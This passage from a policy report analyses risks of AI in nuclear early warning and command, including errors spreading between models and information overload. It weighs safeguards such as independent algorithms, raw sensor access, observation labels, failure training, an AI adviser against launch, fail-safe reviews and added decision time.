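Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, and sees clear value and little risk in using it for warhead design, safety and security. But he worries about errors spreading from one model to another. One model might misread a satellite image, and the error could enter an intelligence summary that another model uses to estimate the threat. The president could then hear three assessments that seem to agree but are all based on the same mistake. He also expects enemies to exploit the connections between models, for example with fabricated recordings of leaders' statements. He thinks the dangers of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

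Slovic and Lin objected in October 2026 that AI can flood leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. Their objection applies even if every output is accurate. A president who gains three minutes from faster software and spends them reading more analysis has gained nothing. These objections apply most strongly to software that assesses an enemy's intentions for a leader, and least to software that checks an alarm for known faults.

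### Matching safeguards to failures

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". There are several candidate safeguards, but the evidence for them varies greatly.

| Safeguard | Failure it is meant to stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent algorithms | A mistake in one program | A proposal; shared errors are likely |
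| Access to separate sensor data | False data entering where reports are merged | It worked in 1979 and 1980, but people often fail to look |
| Labels that report observations | Mistaking a conclusion for a fact | A proposal with indirect support |
| Training that includes machine failures | Unchecked trust | Short experiments, mostly on students |
| An AI that argues against launch | Early agreement on a false alarm | A proposal |
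| Fail-safe reviews | Faults that nobody has noticed | A mixed record from similar reviews |
| More time | Launching before the error comes to light | Strong, at least for false reports of incoming missiles |

### Two algorithms and separate data

If two programs have to agree before the system reports an attack, an error in one should not be enough to cause a false alarm. How well this works depends on how independent the programs are. Two teams can write different code but train their programs on the same simulated attacks or feed them the same merged data, so a flaw in what they share could cause both programs to make the same error. Running one language model twice gives even less protection.

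Engineers would also have to decide what happens when the two programs disagree. If each independently misses 1% of real attacks, a system that requires both to agree will miss about 2%. If either program can raise the alarm alone, the system will miss fewer attacks but produce up to twice as many false alarms. It may be best to apply neither rule and show officers the disagreement, because it means at least one program is wrong.

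Access to raw data has the best historical record of any technical safeguard. In both major NORAD false alarms, officers elsewhere discovered the error because some of their sensor data bypassed NORAD's equipment. But access alone did not help many of the students in Skitka's research or the captain of the Vincennes, who did not check the correct readings available to them.

Access to raw warning data should therefore come with a rule that somebody must check it, like the rule SAC adopted after June 1980 for alerting its bombers. A modern version could assign one officer solely to check the separate sensor feeds during an alarm, and withhold the merged picture until that officer had reported what they showed. The officer would need only one satellite feed and one radar feed to catch many errors, not all the raw data from a modern warning network, which nobody could read in time.

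### Labels and disclosure

War on the Rocks suggests labels that report an observation ("fueling") instead of a conclusion ("preparing to launch"). No experiment has tested this change on warning officers. The "F-14" label on the large screens of the Vincennes gives some indirect support for it, since the crew would have asked more questions about a label such as "military code received once".

Such labels have limits, because even "fueling" is a conclusion drawn from images or heat readings. Designers have to decide how close to the raw signal the labels should be, and officers still need someone to draw a conclusion. Simply telling officers to be careful is unlikely to help, since adding the word "Verify" to the computer's messages made no difference in Skitka's experiment.

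Shanahan also wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and wants leaders to know what role AI played in the advice they receive. This would help because a general may present a machine's conclusion in the same words as a human one. It would not necessarily make leaders more sceptical, since people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey often followed advice that they knew came from an AI. Disclosure would be more useful if it also showed the president which apparently separate assessments relied on the same model.

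Someone would first have to map how AI in intelligence, conventional weapons and office software could influence nuclear decisions, and Shanahan calls for studies to do this. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and the map would need revising whenever one of them changed.

### Training and an AI opponent

Tao's and Skitka's studies provide some experimental support for training that includes machine failures, but both experiments were short. Neither shows whether the effect would last through years of work with a reliable system, so crews would probably need regular exercises in which the software is wrong without warning. The exercises should also include cases in which the software correctly contradicts the officers, because otherwise the officers may learn to ignore it.

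Another proposal would assign an AI to argue against launch during every alarm, because several people on one conference call can quickly settle on the same mistaken view. But since the AI would always argue for waiting, its conclusion would give officers no information, and they would soon learn to discount its advice. Its arguments would be useful only if they pointed to facts that somebody could check, such as a radar that should have detected the missiles by now but has not, or a notice of a research launch.

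An AI opponent could also wrongly persuade officers that a real attack is a false alarm. For a country with submarines that can retaliate later, this mistake is usually less disastrous than launching on a false alarm, but a government without them might refuse to take the risk. If the AI opponent used the same model or data as the warning software, it could also miss the same error. Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply by adding such an adviser to an experiment like Tao's, with both false alarms and real attacks.

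### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government has experts look for ways that a mistake, a fault or an intruder in its weapons and command systems could cause a launch. The review requires no treaty and no disclosure of findings to rivals, so any nuclear-armed state could start one immediately. A government could also help meet the UN resolution's request that states inform others about their safeguards by announcing that it had done a review and describing the method, without revealing the weaknesses.

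Such reviews can reveal hazards that are obvious once someone looks for them. A review led NORAD to stop testing its lines with blank attack warnings, but only after the June 1980 alarm. Boeing's safety board examined the altimeter problem before the Turkish Airlines crash, but concluded that pilots would step in.

Reviewers of an AI system should be wary of concluding that a fault is acceptable because an officer would notice it. They should test whether officers do notice it, using unannounced exercises. They would also have to repeat the review after major software updates, and include systems outside nuclear command that feed information into it.

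### More time

Giving leaders more time postpones the deadline for a decision, whereas the other safeguards are meant to help people recognise an error before that deadline. If leaders wait until the predicted time of impact and nothing explodes, they know the alarm was false, whether a chip, a test scenario, sunlight or a neural network caused it. Extra time therefore protects against unforeseen errors more completely than any other safeguard.

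If the attack is real, a country that waits may lose its silo missiles and part of its command system. It can accept that loss only if enough other weapons and communications survive. Lin points out that a country without silo missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. A country could also keep its silo missiles and plan never to fire them on warning alone. This policy would cost little to adopt, but a president could reverse it in a crisis, and rivals could not verify it.

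More time does not protect against every error. A conventional attack could destroy sensors and communications, and leaders could then misinterpret real explosions. People can also use the extra hours badly, and a mistaken assessment of an enemy's intentions may remain convincing for days. But the worst feature of a launch on warning is that nobody can correct it afterwards, and waiting would prevent such a launch in response to the most common type of false alarm on record.

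The countries that most need this safeguard are the least able to adopt it. A state with a few exposed missiles cannot simply decide to wait, and submarines or well-hidden mobile launchers take years and a lot of money to build. Its rivals can make waiting harder by developing AI that reliably tracks submarines and mobile launchers. Shanahan considers such AI especially destabilising because it would weaken confidence in retaliation and encourage a first strike. An agreement not to build these tracking systems would give every side more time, but Lin thinks nobody could verify an agreement of this kind.
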